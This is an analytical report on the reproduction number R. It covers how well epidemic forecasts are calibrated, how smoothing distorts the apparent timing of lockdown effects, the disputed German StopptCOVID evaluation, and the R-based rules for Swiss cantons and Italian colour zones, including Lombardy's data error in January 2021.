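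The agency runs related checks, comparing predicted visits with the final counts and the forecast direction with the actual change. CDC's *Partnership Spotlight* describes an evaluation with New Mexico's health department in which R estimates, combined with other metrics, gave a reliable early indication of rising COVID-19 transmission. That evaluation used the earlier EpiNow2 method, and an early warning can be reliable even if the probabilities are poorly calibrated. EpiNow2's probabilities may have been too extreme, since its intervals for influenza were too narrow in Goldwasser and colleagues' comparison.

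### Forecasts at turning points

Forecast hubs provide much more evidence about calibration, though for case and hospital counts rather than R. A hub collects forecasts from many teams each week in a common format and combines them into an ensemble. The CDC's influenza hub, FluSight, uses the median of the submitted forecasts. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts for influenza*, calculated how often that ensemble's intervals contained the number of weekly hospital admissions up to three weeks ahead.

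| Season | National: 50% intervals | National: 95% intervals | States: 50% intervals | States: 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 57.7% | 80.8% | 46.3% | 81.2% |
| 2023–24 | 44.2% | 90.7% | 50.7% | 92.1% |
| 2024–25 | 70.2% | 91.7% | 61.3% | 91.4% |

In 2024–25 the 50% intervals were too wide and the 95% intervals slightly too narrow. This pattern would arise if the intervals were too wide in ordinary weeks and the forecasts were badly wrong in a few, and admissions that season had several peaks and changed rapidly. The ensemble still beat the no-change baseline, whose WIS was 78% higher nationally.

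Average coverage over a season can hide poor coverage in the weeks that matter most to a government. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* found that coverage was lowest in the week of the peak, at the end of December 2023. The ensemble's 50% interval missed both the rise in November and the fall in January. Nine of the 28 models did worse than the baseline over the season. CDC routinely warns, as in *Flu Hospital Admissions as of March 5, 2025* (2025), that its forecasts may not reliably predict rapid changes in trend.

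Hubs elsewhere had similar trouble with turning points, though not always with the width of their intervals. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* evaluated forecasts from 2020 to 2022 and found that they tended to overshoot peaks and undershoot the start and end of waves. In its examples from early 2022, however, the observed peaks still fell within the intervals. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2026), which covers 26 European countries over two winters, found the intervals broadly reliable but generally too narrow, especially in some countries.

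In New Zealand, by contrast, forecast intervals were wider than necessary. Plank and colleagues found that 99.5% of COVID-19 case counts in 2025 fell within the 95% intervals of forecasts up to 28 days ahead. Yet the forecasts were slow to pick up the rise at the start of the season, so intervals that include a new wave can still give little warning of it.

Giving more weight to models that have recently done well doesn't reliably solve the problem. Frutos and colleagues tried weights based on performance over the previous two, four or six weeks. The median ensemble with six-week weights did better than the unweighted one in the first two seasons but worse in the third, perhaps because its weights adapted too slowly to rapid changes. Weighting also can't help when nothing in the data yet indicates a coming change. In *A sequential ensemble approach to epidemic modeling* (2025), researchers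 cut off the data just before a sharp increase in transmission, and none of their models anticipated it.

Few of these evaluations score the predicted direction of the trend, which is closest to what R is used for. Kennedy and colleagues, mostly at the UK Health Security Agency, did so for England's hospital forecasts in the winter of 2024–25. They classed a change of at least 20% over 14 days as an increase or a decrease, and any smaller change as stable. With a four-day generation interval, "stable" corresponds to an R between about 0.94 and 1.05.

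They scored the probabilities of the three trends with the ranked probability score, a version of the Brier score for ordered categories. Suppose a forecast gives 10% to a decrease, 30% to a stable trend and 60% to an increase. It scores 0.09 if admissions increase, 0.19 if they are stable and 0.59 if they decrease. The score is worst for a decrease because that is two categories away from an increase, the most likely outcome in the forecast.

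The agency's 90% intervals for admissions contained close to 90% of the counts, apart from a drop in mid-November when influenza rose earlier than expected. The trend with the highest probability was the right one much less often:

| Disease | Nation | Regions | Local health areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 56% | 33% | 35% |
| Influenza | 63% | 59% | 51% |

Forecasts of regional and local COVID-19 trends were hardly better than guessing, since picking one of the three categories at random would be right 33% of the time. COVID-19 admissions changed little that winter, and the forecasts did worst in weeks when admissions were stable but the ensemble had given stability a low probability. The 20% cut-off exaggerates some of these errors, since a forecast of 21% growth counts as wrong if the actual figure is 19%.

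A model that predicts the number of admissions well may predict their direction poorly. Kennedy and colleagues compared the published national influenza forecasts with combinations of three models that they refitted after the season. The published forecasts were 47% better than the combinations on counts, measured by a population-adjusted weighted interval score (WIS), but 22% worse on direction.

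## Judging whether a measure worked from the R curve

Officials tend to credit a restriction when R falls soon after it begins, while critics can argue that it was unnecessary if R seems to have fallen beforehand. Both arguments depend on dating the fall correctly.

Even when the date of a fall in R is correct, the cause can be unclear. A partial lockdown began in Germany on 2 November 2020. According to a December report from the COVID-19 Simulator (2020), a model at Saarland University, R dropped from 1.55 to 1.15 on 27 October, to 1.01 from 5 November and to 0.97 from 18 November. More than two thirds of the total fall therefore came before the lockdown. The researchers attributed the first drop to the announcement of the lockdown, in which case the lockdown would deserve some credit for it. But people may instead have become more careful because cases were rising, and R might then have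 fallen without the lockdown. The first two drops were highly statistically significant (p < 0.0001), but this doesn't show what caused them.

### How blurred infection dates distort the fall

ETH Zurich's published curve in spring 2020 seemed to show much of the fall in R happening before Switzerland's lockdown began on 17 March. Petermann and Wyler (2020), in *A pitfall in estimating the effective reproductive number Rt for COVID-19*, argued that the method had created this pattern. ETH Zurich estimated infection dates by subtracting a randomly drawn delay from the date of each case report, which blurs sudden changes.

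In their example, people infect others exactly one day after catching the disease. R is 2 up to day 6 and 0.8 from day 7. The incubation period and the delay from symptoms to report each average five days, with a standard deviation of one day. The real delays and the randomly drawn ones used to estimate infection dates both vary, so the estimated dates have errors with a standard deviation of two days (√(1 + 1 + 1 + 1)).

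The table shows approximate R values calculated from those dates. The last column shows the results of RKI's simpler method for the same epidemic. RKI knew the symptom onset dates for most German cases and subtracted the average incubation period from them, which reduces the standard deviation of the errors to one day.

| Day | True R | Random delays subtracted from report dates | Average incubation period subtracted from symptom dates |
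|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.53 | 1.97 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 1.36 | 1.78 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 1.20 | 1.38 |
| 7 | 0.80 | 1.06 | 1.01 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

On day 6 the true R is still 2, but with random delays the estimate has already fallen two thirds of the way to 0.8. If a lockdown began on day 7, it would look from the curve as if earlier, milder measures had caused most of the fall, although in this example they had no effect. RKI's method is more accurate, but about half of the fall still appears too early.

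Blurring can make the estimated R start falling too early but cross 1 too late. The true R drops below 1 on day 7, but the estimate with random delays does so on day 8, because R started much further above 1 than it ended below it. The date when the estimate starts to fall and the date when it crosses 1 can therefore support opposite conclusions about the same lockdown.

To test their argument on Swiss data, Petermann and Wyler looked for a series of infections that would reproduce the confirmed cases once the delays were added. R calculated from this series fell more sharply around 17 March than in ETH Zurich's published curve. When they applied ETH Zurich's random delays to the same series, the result closely matched that curve. They concluded that ETH Zurich's method underestimated the lockdown's effect. The match shows that a sharp fall could have produced the gradual published curve,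 though other series of infections might fit the case counts about as well.

Petermann and Wyler first posted their criticism in May 2020. ETH Zurich later replaced random delays with deconvolution. When Huisman and colleagues described the new method in 2022, they cited Petermann and Wyler's article, among others, on the risk of smoothing out sudden changes. The new method reduced this risk but did not remove it, because it smooths the case counts over 21 days before deconvolving them.

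### Was R already below 1 when lockdowns began?

Huisman and colleagues used the new method to publish daily estimates for 170 countries. Because they dated R to the time of infection, they could compare it directly with the dates of restrictions. Critics of lockdowns had often argued that R was already below 1 when the strictest measures began in spring 2020, which would mean infections were falling anyway.

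To test this, the researchers chose 20 European countries with good enough data. All except Sweden had a nationwide lockdown, meaning some form of stay-at-home order. Before the lockdown, the 95% interval for R was entirely above 1 in 15 of the other 19 countries, entirely below 1 in Denmark and Germany, and included 1 in the Netherlands and Slovenia. The central estimate fell below 1 a median of ten days after the lockdown began, ranging from eight days before it in Denmark to 35 days after it in Russia. It fell below 1 after five days in Switzerland and 12 in Spain.

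For a wider comparison, they used an index that scores the strictness of each government's restrictions from 0 to 100. A country with closed schools, partly closed borders, information campaigns and a ban on gatherings of more than ten people would score slightly above 50. In 35 of 42 countries, R was clearly above 1 before the index first passed 50. The comparison required an estimate of R from before that date, so it left out countries that had acted before they had enough cases to estimate it, as many in Africa did.

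These results are good evidence against the claim that R had generally fallen below 1 before lockdowns, but much weaker evidence of how far lockdowns reduced R. For example, a country would count among the 15 if voluntary caution had cut R from 3 to 1.3 and a lockdown had then cut it to 0.9, even though most of the reduction came before the lockdown.

The long gaps in some countries between lockdown and the fall in R also need explaining. If a lockdown reduces transmission at once and the infection dates are right, R should fall the same day. Smoothing, slow compliance or continued spread within households could explain part of the delay, but a gap of ten days or more leaves time for other causes to contribute to the fall.

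Where the gap was short, smoothing made the order of events uncertain. Huisman and colleagues could not rule out that the true R was already below 1 before the lockdowns in Austria and Switzerland, where the gaps were four and five days. Their result for Germany depended heavily on whether they used symptom dates or case reports.

They also compared weekly changes in the index with changes in R up to May 2021. In Europe, R tended to fall when governments tightened restrictions, and the largest increases in strictness preceded larger falls by one to two weeks. Relaxing restrictions had more varied effects on every continent. Reopening restaurants may not simply reverse the effect of closing them, because people may still be cautious, and testing, contact tracing and quarantine may continue. How far R falls after a closure is therefore a poor guide to how far it will rise after reopening.

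### Germany's official evaluation

Germany's health ministry commissioned RKI in 2020 to evaluate the country's restrictions. The study, known as StopptCOVID, covered March 2020 to August 2021 and used a regression model to relate R in each federal state to 51 variables describing restrictions. The model uses the logarithm of R, so each measure multiplies R by a fixed factor. For example, two measures that each cut R by 20% would together cut it by 36%, because 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

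an der Heiden, Hicketier and Bremer (2023), in *Wirksamkeit und Wirkung von anti-epidemischen Maßnahmen*, concluded that no single measure had been enough to control the epidemic. Infections fell only when measures in several areas of life were combined, and the effect of one measure could be judged only in the context of the others. The study also concluded that stricter restrictions had reduced spread further and that restrictions had prevented a severe overload of the health system before vaccines were available.

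The timing of the effects was harder to explain, because the model fitted the data best when restrictions affected R one day before they came into force. RKI attributed this to people changing their behaviour in anticipation. Baumgarten, Beige and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation der Wirksamkeit von Corona-Maßnahmen in Deutschland*, objected that RKI had asserted this without sufficient evidence.

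Mobile-phone data provide some independent evidence that behaviour changed early. Researchers at TU Berlin (2023) found that people in Germany cut their time away from home to about 70% of its usual level at the start of the first wave, and credited this change with ending the wave. But such data can't show how much of the change was voluntary and how much was a response to announcements or to rules already in force.

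Baumgarten and colleagues also argued that the model could attribute a coincidental fall in R to restrictions. Governments usually impose restrictions when cases are rising, and R may then fall for other reasons. For example, the researchers calculated that Sweden's R averaged 1.26 during Germany's first lockdown and 1.59 in the weeks before and after it, although Sweden had no lockdown. Sweden did have milder restrictions, and its people may also have become more careful, so this comparison doesn't show that Germany's lockdown had no effect. Baumgarten and colleagues acknowledge that restrictions can lower R.

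Another objection was that the model assumed that Alpha raised R by about 35% and Delta by about 82%, rather than estimating how much more infectious these variants were. If these figures were too high, the model would overestimate how much restrictions, vaccination or the season lowered R.

The German government defended the study in *Die StopptCOVID-Studie des Robert Koch-Instituts* (2024), a reply to questions in parliament. It said that RKI had followed scientific standards, but accepted that voluntary changes in behaviour could affect R and that changes in testing could do so temporarily. It also said that the study could not assess many measures separately because some, such as those for primary and secondary schools, began and ended at nearly the same times and so had correlations above 75%. Hicketier and an der Heiden (2024), who released the data and code in *StopptCOVID-Studie*,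 also noted that RKI could analyse such measures only in combination.

### The reanalysis with nine methods

In *Uncertainty and Inconsistency of COVID-19 Non-Pharmaceutical Intervention Effects*, Müller, Padberg and colleagues (2025) used the released data to repeat the evaluation. They reproduced the official results almost exactly, then applied nine other statistical methods to the same data. The peer-reviewed version appeared in January 2026.

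The original model explained 83% of the variation (R² = 0.831), but it treated each day's error as independent of the previous day's. If R was higher than the model predicted on Monday, it was usually higher than predicted on Tuesday too. The Durbin–Watson statistic, which is about 2 for independent errors, was around 0.2 or lower in every state. That implies a correlation of about 0.9 or higher between one day's error and the next.

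Treating such errors as independent greatly overstates how much information the data contain. If the correlation fades steadily with time, an average over the study's 549 days is only about as precise as one over 29 independent days, and its confidence interval must be more than four times as wide as one that assumes independence. The correction for a particular restriction depends on how often it changed and how much its timing differed between states.

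The restrictions also overlapped, which made their effects hard to separate. A variance inflation factor measures how much a variable's overlap with the others reduces the precision of its estimated effect. Some restrictions had factors above 100, meaning that the other variables in the model explained more than 99% of the variation in when those restrictions applied. Their standard errors were therefore more than ten times as large as they would have been without the overlap. With this much overlap, small changes to the model can shift the estimated effect from one restriction to another.

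Müller and colleagues based their main conclusions on six of the nine methods, all of which could recover the official effects from data simulated with those effects. The six methods' confidence intervals were generally much wider than RKI's official ones, although two of the methods often gave intervals just as narrow. The table shows how many of the six gave a statistically clear association with R for some of the highest-ranked factors.

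| Factor | Methods with a clear association |
|---|---|
| Vaccination | 5 of 6 |
| Easter and Christmas | 5 of 6 |
| Restrictions in public spaces | 5 of 6 |
| Stricter restrictions on services | 4 of 6 |
| Stricter restrictions on child care | 4 of 6 |
| Milder restrictions on night life | 3 of 6 |

The agreement is weaker than it looks in the table, because three of the six methods kept RKI's effect estimates and only recalculated the intervals. The other three sometimes attributed reductions in R to different measures. One attributed a reduction of more than 10% to masks and to stay-at-home orders, and a much smaller effect than RKI's to restrictions in public spaces. Methods outside the main group tended to attribute more of the reduction to physical distancing. Distancing rules and restrictions in public spaces both began early in the pandemic, so it is hard to separate their effects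 reliably with these data.

The two studies also disagree about whether stricter measures reduce R more. Müller and colleagues found the intervals too wide to tell, and for public spaces even the central estimates showed no extra benefit. But a wide interval isn't evidence that a measure failed. An interval from a 35% reduction in R to a 5% increase, for example, would be compatible with a large benefit or none.

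Even the wider intervals may be too narrow, because the reanalysis treated the R estimates as exact, as RKI had, and kept RKI's assumed variant effects and delay of minus one day. Müller and colleagues point out that RKI's smoothing made changes in R appear late. Correcting this would place the fall in R even further ahead of the restrictions. They also found that the data wrongly showed no restrictions on child care in Mecklenburg-Vorpommern in 2020, although the state had closed its nurseries.

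Four of the eight researchers had signed a call for a review of Germany's pandemic policy, and a fifth, Daniel Haake, had co-written the 2023 critique. But their code is public, and the evidence of correlated errors doesn't depend on their views about restrictions.

RKI has continued to defend the measures as a whole. Its president, Lars Schaade, told the Bundestag that they had helped reduce transmission overall, but that the effect of individual measures could be estimated only later. The reanalysis doesn't directly contradict this, since it mainly concerns individual measures.

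### Separating a measure from other changes

Suppose R falls from 1.5 to 0.9, a reduction of 40%, in a week when restaurants close and people also become more careful. The closure might have cut transmission by a third and voluntary caution by a tenth, or the other way round. The R curve would be the same in both cases, so even a perfect estimate of R would not show which had happened. Warmer weather or a school holiday in the same week could also explain part of the fall.

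Studies of a single R curve can therefore support a conclusion about the combined effect of everything that changed, if the dates are accurate. They can also rule out some explanations. For instance, if R was clearly above 1 when a lockdown began, earlier changes had not yet been enough to make infections fall. But these studies are poor evidence for ranking measures that began together or for deciding which to lift first.

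Comparing places that acted at different times can help. For example, R might fall from 1.3 to 1.0 in a state that closes restaurants and from 1.3 to 1.1 in a neighbouring state that doesn't. An analyst who looked only at the first state would credit the closure with a 23% reduction. If the two states would otherwise have followed the same course, the closure reduced R by only 9%, from 1.1 to 1.0. A change in testing that affected both states equally would cancel out. The comparison fails if the first state closed its restaurants because its outbreak was already different, or if its closure made people in the second state more careful.

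Baumgarten and colleagues recommend comparisons of this kind, and one of the six methods in the reanalysis works in a similar way. That method showed clear benefits only for restrictions on night life. Its interval for vaccination was very wide because all the states vaccinated at nearly the same pace, which left little difference to compare.

Müller and colleagues suggest planning future restrictions so that their effects are easier to measure, with enough time before and after each change and with control groups where benefits and harms seem roughly balanced. But if officials space out restrictions and the first one doesn't bring R below 1, infections keep growing while officials wait to see its effect before adding a second.

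## Legal thresholds based on R in Switzerland and Italy

Switzerland and Italy both wrote thresholds for R into law in the winter of 2020–21. These thresholds helped determine which Swiss cantons could keep their restaurants open and which Italian regions went into lockdown. In both countries, some of the R estimates that officials relied on later changed, for very different reasons.

### The Swiss exemption

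From 12 December 2020, the Swiss government, called the Federal Council (Bundesrat in German, Conseil fédéral in French), required restaurants, bars, shops, museums and sports facilities to close at 7 p.m. The Conseil fédéral's *Ordonnance COVID-19 situation particulière* (2020) let a canton, one of the country's 26 states, extend these hours if it met three conditions:

- R had been below 1 for at least seven consecutive days, according to ETH Zurich's estimates.
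- The canton had fewer new infections per 100,000 people over the last seven days than Switzerland as a whole.
- The canton had enough capacity for contact tracing and health care.

Restaurants in these cantons could stay open until 11 p.m. A canton had to withdraw the extension immediately if R was above 1 for three consecutive days or if it no longer met either of the other conditions.

The exemption was meant as a concession to cantons that had already imposed strict measures and reduced infections, according to speaking notes for the Swiss president published by her department, UVEK. But those cantons had reached a low R under the measures that the exemption let them relax.

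In its notes to the ordinance, *Covid-19-Verordnung besondere Lage* (2020), the interior department (EDI) told cantons to use the last seven available daily values and check them every day. It acknowledged that these values were about ten days old, but called them a good indicator of current infections. The notes don't mention uncertainty intervals, although ETH Zurich published them. A canton with seven values of 0.99 therefore qualified even if every interval extended well above 1.

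The two waiting periods gave some protection against small fluctuations. A canton that already had the exemption could keep it through one or two days above 1, while a canton without it had to wait for seven days below 1. (The notes were inconsistent on this, as one passage implied that a single value above 1 would end the exemption.) The protection was weaker than it looks, because three consecutive values above 1 were far from independent signs of growth. Each published value was an average over three days, so the values for three consecutive days all included the middle day, and ETH Zurich had also smoothed the case counts beforehand.

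The delay also limited how quickly the rule could work. Suppose R in an exempt canton jumped from 0.9 to 1.3. The third value above 1 would appear about 12 days later, even if the estimates responded to the change immediately. With a four-day generation interval, 12 days is three generations, so daily infections would have more than doubled (1.3³ = 2.2) before the canton had to act.

### Which cantons gained and lost it

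On 11 December, the day the government announced the rule, the six French-speaking cantons of Vaud, Neuchâtel, Fribourg, Geneva, Jura and Valais met the conditions and decided to use the exemption. In a joint statement, *Les cantons romands optent pour le maintien de l'ouverture des restaurants* (Etat de Vaud, 2020), they acknowledged that they might have to reverse the decision at any time. Valais chose to close restaurants at 10 p.m. instead of 11. Schüpfer (2020) reported in *Im Wallis dürfen die Beizen bis 22 Uhr offen bleiben* that the canton's R was 0.88 and that its health minister called the policy a balancing act.

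A week later, the government decided to close restaurants, cultural venues and sports facilities altogether from 22 December. The Federal Council's *Coronavirus* (2020), which announced the decision, described infections as very high and still rising. Cantons could still claim an exemption, which now determined whether restaurants could open at all. The Bundesrat's *Covid-19-Verordnung besondere Lage* (2020) changed the test for an exemption, specifying the threshold as 1.00, to fall to 0.90 on 5 January. It also made the figures published by the Federal Office of Public Health decisive instead of those on ETH Zurich's website.

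Three days before this decision, the French-speaking cantons had asked to see the effects of the 11 December measures before the government added more. In their statement, *L'idée d'un système fédéral de référence en matière de restrictions sanitaires* (Etat de Vaud, 2020), they supported a federal system based on R but complained that decisions in quick succession caused instability. Estimates of R lagged by ten days, so the first one under the new closing times could not appear until about 22 December, the day the wider closures began. Waiting for it would have been risky, since hospitals were already under severe pressure.

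Some of the cantons soon lost their exemption. Le News' *Covid restaurants and cafes to close across French speaking Switzerland* (2020) listed the values of R for 7 December and the closing dates:

| Canton | R for 7 December | Restaurants closed | Required by the federal rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jura | 1.38 | 22 December | Yes |
| Bern | 1.06 | 22 December | Yes |
| Geneva | 1.05 | 23 December | Yes |
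| Valais | 0.93 | 26 December | No |
| Fribourg | 0.92 | 26 December | No |
| Vaud | 0.91 | 26 December | No |
| Neuchâtel | 0.90 | 26 December | No |

Of the six cantons that had claimed the exemption on 11 December, only Jura and Geneva closed because the rule required it. The last four could have stayed open but chose to act together with their neighbours.

### Geneva's ten days

The delay affected how the rule applied to Geneva. The canton's weekly bulletin for 7 to 13 December, Canton de Genève's *Point épidémiologique hebdomadaire* (2020), put R at 0.88 for 1 December, up from 0.78 a week earlier and 0.62 the week before that. It warned that Geneva had recently relaxed its measures and that infections could soon rise again. The canton still qualified for the exemption because R was below 1, and the rule did not take into account whether it was rising.

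In the following week's bulletin, also titled *Point épidémiologique hebdomadaire* (2020), R was 1.03 for 7 December and had been above 1 since 5 December. By this estimate, R had crossed the threshold a week before the exemption took effect. Geneva had qualified only because the estimates were late, and the extended opening hours could not have caused the rise in R that ended them.

The evidence for growth was also weak. Geneva had about 147 cases a day, or 441 in a three-day window. For an R estimate of 1.03, Poisson noise alone gives a standard deviation of about 0.05 and a 73% probability that R was above 1. Overdispersion would make growth even less certain. Weekly cases were almost unchanged, at 1,033 and then 1,028, although tests had risen by 37%, apparently because many people wanted one before travelling.

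The cantonal government announced the closure on 21 December in Canton de Genève's *COVID-19* (2020). It explained that Geneva had met the R condition on the figures received on Friday 18 December but no longer did on Monday. It also cited the high number of cases and the strain on hospitals as reasons for closing.

Under later estimates, Geneva might have lost the exemption on a different date. According to the early January bulletin, *Point épidémiologique hebdomadaire* (2021), R "passed" 1.00 on 9 December, but it does not specify the direction. If R rose above 1 that day, the first estimates had placed the rise four days too early, and the rule would have required closure about four days later. If R fell below 1 that day, the revised estimates were still compatible with a brief rise beforehand. ETH Zurich revised its Swiss estimates down considerably in December, which makes the first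 reading plausible. A similar revision could have put Bern's 1.06 below the threshold too, but Jura's 1.38 left much more room for error.

By the time of the January bulletin, Geneva's estimated R for 21 December, two days before its restaurants closed, was 0.91. That would have been low enough under the December threshold if R had stayed there for a week. It was too high for the new threshold of 0.90, but only by 0.01, which was much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate.

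The national figures followed a similar course. At the end of December, Swissinfo reported a national R estimate of 0.86 for 18 December, the day the government decided on the wider closures. By that estimate, infections had begun to fall before the closures took effect. The earlier evening closures may have helped, but people may also have sought fewer tests over Christmas, which would have made R look too low. The government was wary of the fall and kept the closures in place.

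The threshold for infections also changed over time, because each canton was compared with the national average. Geneva's health service pointed out that most other cantons were under tighter restrictions, so the average was likely to fall. An exempt canton with a steady number of cases could therefore lose its exemption if cases fell elsewhere.

The Bundesrat's *Covid-19-Verordnung besondere Lage* (2021) abolished the exemption from 9 January, four weeks after the government introduced it. The government wanted to stop people from travelling to other cantons to shop and eat out, as had happened when Geneva closed its shops and restaurants, according to Le News' *Covid federal restrictions set to run until end of February* (2021). More accurate estimates of R would not have solved this problem, since one canton's restrictions could affect transmission in neighbouring cantons.

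### The February revision

In early February 2021, Swiss cases were falling while the published R was slightly above 1. When journalists asked about this on 3 February, Patrick Mathys of the Federal Office of Public Health said that R reflected the situation ten days earlier. He added that an R slightly above 1 implied stable or slightly rising cases over the next few days.

Cases kept falling, and two days later ETH Zurich lowered its estimate for 22 January from 1.01 to 0.92. Its newest estimate, for 26 January, was 0.88, and most cantons' estimates also fell below 1. The new figures fitted the case counts better, since cases had fallen by 12% in a week, which corresponds to an R of about 0.91 if the generation interval is five days.

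The revised value was within the original 95% interval for 22 January (0.88 to 1.15), though near the lower end. If the errors were roughly normal, the probability that infections had been growing, based on this interval, was about 56%. The health office's public dashboard showed the 1.01 without the interval, so readers could not see that the estimate was compatible with a clear decline, and a routine revision looked like the correction of a mistake.

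ETH Zurich had widened its intervals only on 26 January, and the revised value might well have fallen outside an earlier, narrower interval. The exemption had ended by then, so the revision did not affect any canton's right to open. In December, a change of 0.09 would have been enough to move Bern or Geneva across the threshold.

A later parliamentary evaluation, Parlamentarische Verwaltungskontrolle's *Nutzung der wissenschaftlichen Erkenntnisse durch das BAG in der Coronakrise* (2023), concluded that the health office had not actively communicated uncertainties. Its analysis of press conferences covered masks and private gatherings rather than R, so it supports the broader criticism but does not explain why the dashboard left out the interval.

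### Guide values instead of a trigger

In March 2021 the government adopted a looser approach, with one set of guide values for relaxing restrictions and another for tightening them. The Federal Office of Public Health (BAG in German) compared them with the latest figures on 12 April in BAG's *Richtwerte für Öffnungen* (2021):

| Indicator | Latest figure | Guide value for opening | Guide value for tightening |
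|---|---|---|---|
| Cases per 100,000 people in 14 days | 300.4 | 229.9 or less | 350 |
| COVID-19 patients in intensive care | 179.5 | Below 250 | 300 |
| R | 1.14 | Below 1.0 | 1.15 |
| Hospital admissions per day | 60.7 | 55.3 or less | 80 |
| Deaths per day | 8.7 | 7.3 or less | None |

On 12 April, only intensive care occupancy met the guide value for opening. R was 0.01 below the value at which the government would consider tightening restrictions, and this estimate was for 30 March, 13 days earlier. On 14 April, the government decided to relax them anyway. From 19 April, restaurants could serve customers outdoors, and cinemas and gyms could reopen.

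Uncertainty about R can't explain this decision, because an R of 1.14 was well above the guide value for opening and three other indicators had also missed theirs. The government could give more weight to other considerations because the guide values had no automatic effect. It confirmed this a week later in a fact sheet, BAG's *Covid-19* (2021). This flexibility avoided sudden closures like those in December, but businesses could not use the values to predict what the government would do.

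Late reports affected the guide values themselves. For cases, admissions and deaths, the values for opening were the levels on 22 March, when the government had last relaxed restrictions. The first figure for daily admissions on that date was 44.9, but late reports had since raised it to 55.3. The health office used the higher figure as the guide value and compared it with a recent figure of 60.7 that was still incomplete, which made the situation look better than it probably was. If late reports were to raise the recent figure by the same proportion, it would reach about 75, close to the guide value of 80 for tightening.

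By 21 April, the government had raised the guide values for tightening from 350 to 450 cases per 100,000 people and from 80 to 120 admissions a day, but left the value for R at 1.15. The next phase of its plan would begin after everyone at high risk who wanted a vaccine had received one. The government would then base reopening on whether cases, admissions and intensive care occupancy had been stable or falling in the previous week, and no longer on R. Those figures, unlike R, don't depend on an assumed generation interval.

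### Italy's colour zones

In November 2020 Italy began classifying its regions as yellow, orange or red. In red zones, which had the strictest measures, people could leave home only for work, health or other necessities, most shops closed, and restaurants could offer only takeaway and delivery.

Each week, a national monitoring group combined two assessments of each Italian region. The first assigned the region a transmission scenario based on R. Scenario 1 meant an R below 1, scenario 2 an R from 1 to 1.25, scenario 3 from 1.25 to 1.5, and scenario 4 above that. The second rated the region's overall risk as low, moderate or high, using indicators such as new outbreaks and hospital occupancy. Under rules adopted in January 2021, a region with at least moderate risk became orange in scenario 2 and red in scenario 3. A high-risk region could be orange even if its R was below 1.

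R therefore didn't determine the colour alone, but it could make the difference between orange and red for a region already at moderate or high risk. In mid-January, Lombardy, Italy's most populous region with about 10 million people, was at high overall risk, and its R for 30 December was 1.4, with an interval from 1.38 to 1.43. It became a red zone on 17 January, 18 days after the date the estimate referred to.

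### The Region's objection

The regional government disputed the classification in a document by Regione Lombardia (2021). It pointed out that cases had been almost level in the latest week under review:

| Week | Cases in Lombardy |
|---|---|
| 21 to 27 December | 10,920 |
| 28 December to 3 January | 13,721 |
| 4 to 10 January | 13,469 |

The fall of 1.8% in the last week was hard to reconcile with continued growth at an R of 1.4. The Region objected that the estimate was out of date, not that it was wrong. It considered a higher R consistent with the earlier increase of almost 3,000 cases, and attributed the rapid changes to the Christmas restrictions and holiday travel.

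The Region also thought that the system gave too little weight to the number of infections. Lombardy had 133 cases per 100,000 people in the latest week, compared with a national average of 183. Veneto had 366, but its R was 0.96 and it was not a red zone. The objection is reasonable, since R doesn't measure the size of an epidemic. The monitoring group had recommended strong measures in regions with more than 250 cases per 100,000, whatever their R.

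Finally, the Region argued that the assessment overstated how full its intensive care units were. The calculation used the approximately 1,200 beds that the Region could staff at very short notice, but the Region said it could provide more than 1,800. With the larger number, occupancy would have been below the 30% warning level.

None of these arguments identified the actual error. Cases had risen by 26% between the last two weeks of the year, so an analyst who compared R with the case counts at the time would have found some support for growth. A week later the same comparison would have raised doubts, but the analyst still could not have told whether the estimate was faulty or accurate but out of date.

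### How missing entries raised R to 1.4

Italy's national health institute, the Istituto Superiore di Sanità (ISS), calculated R from the number of people whose symptoms began on each date. Each person's record also had a "clinical status" field for how severe the symptoms were. ISS's *Lombardy* (2021), dated 23 January, explains that Lombardy had submitted many records with an onset date but no clinical status.

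The institute at first counted such people as having symptoms because they had an onset date. If the field was still empty when the region reported that a person had recovered or died, the institute reclassified the person as having no symptoms and removed the case from the calculation. Lombardy had recently marked many of these people as recovered without completing the field. This removed cases from earlier weeks, while similar cases from the latest week still counted.

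Suppose 1,000 people develop symptoms every week and 300 of their records lack a clinical status. The latest week has 1,000 cases, but the previous week has only 700 because the region has already marked its 300 people without a status as recovered. If the generation interval is one week, R appears to be 1.43 (1,000 / 700), although the true value is 1.

This is the opposite of right truncation, because the latest counts were too high compared with earlier ones. A nowcast that added cases for late reports would have made the false growth look even faster. The institute had designed its treatment of incomplete records to avoid overestimating the number of people with symptoms, but the procedure removed cases only after a delay, so the institute overestimated growth.

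Lombardy submitted corrected data on 20 January, and the institute recalculated R. Italian newspapers reported the new value as 0.88. The health minister made Lombardy an orange zone from 24 January, after one week as a red zone. In the simplified example, removing about 37% of the earlier cases would raise R from 0.88 to 1.4.

### Who was responsible

Both sides accepted that changes to Lombardy's data had changed R, but they disagreed about who was at fault. Attilio Fontana, the Region's president, publicly questioned the institute's algorithm. The institute replied that it had used the same algorithm for every region since April without problems, and that it had explained the method in enough detail for regions to reproduce the results. It had also sent each region its estimate every week to check before publication, on the understanding that "silence means assent", and said Lombardy had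 never questioned one. ISS's *Note on the data from Lombardy* (2021), issued earlier that day, stressed that the regions had repeatedly validated their own data.

The institute's explanation accounts for the error well, and the Region's objection supports part of it, since the Region had accepted the value of 1.4 as plausible. But the institute said it had warned Lombardy several times about the incomplete records, so it knew the data had an anomaly and still published an R with an interval only 0.05 wide. The Region was responsible for the missing entries, but the institute handled them in a way that produced apparent growth. A weekly check that counted no reply as approval was not enough to catch the problem.

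### Uncertainty, persistence and correction

The Swiss revision in February reflected ordinary statistical uncertainty, which ETH Zurich's interval had allowed for. In Lombardy, the reported change in R from 1.4 to 0.88 was about ten times the width of the interval. Poisson noise would produce an interval of roughly that width with 12,000 cases, so the interval did not allow for an error in which cases the institute counted.

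The rules also differed in how they dealt with uncertain, brief or mistaken readings:

| | Swiss exemption | Swiss guide values | Italian zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Compared the central estimate with 1, later 0.90 | Used the central estimate, but the government could weigh other evidence | Listed an interval with each estimate |
| Persistence | Seven days below the threshold to gain it, three above to lose it | Used the latest value | One weekly assessment could tighten measures; relaxing them normally took two weeks |
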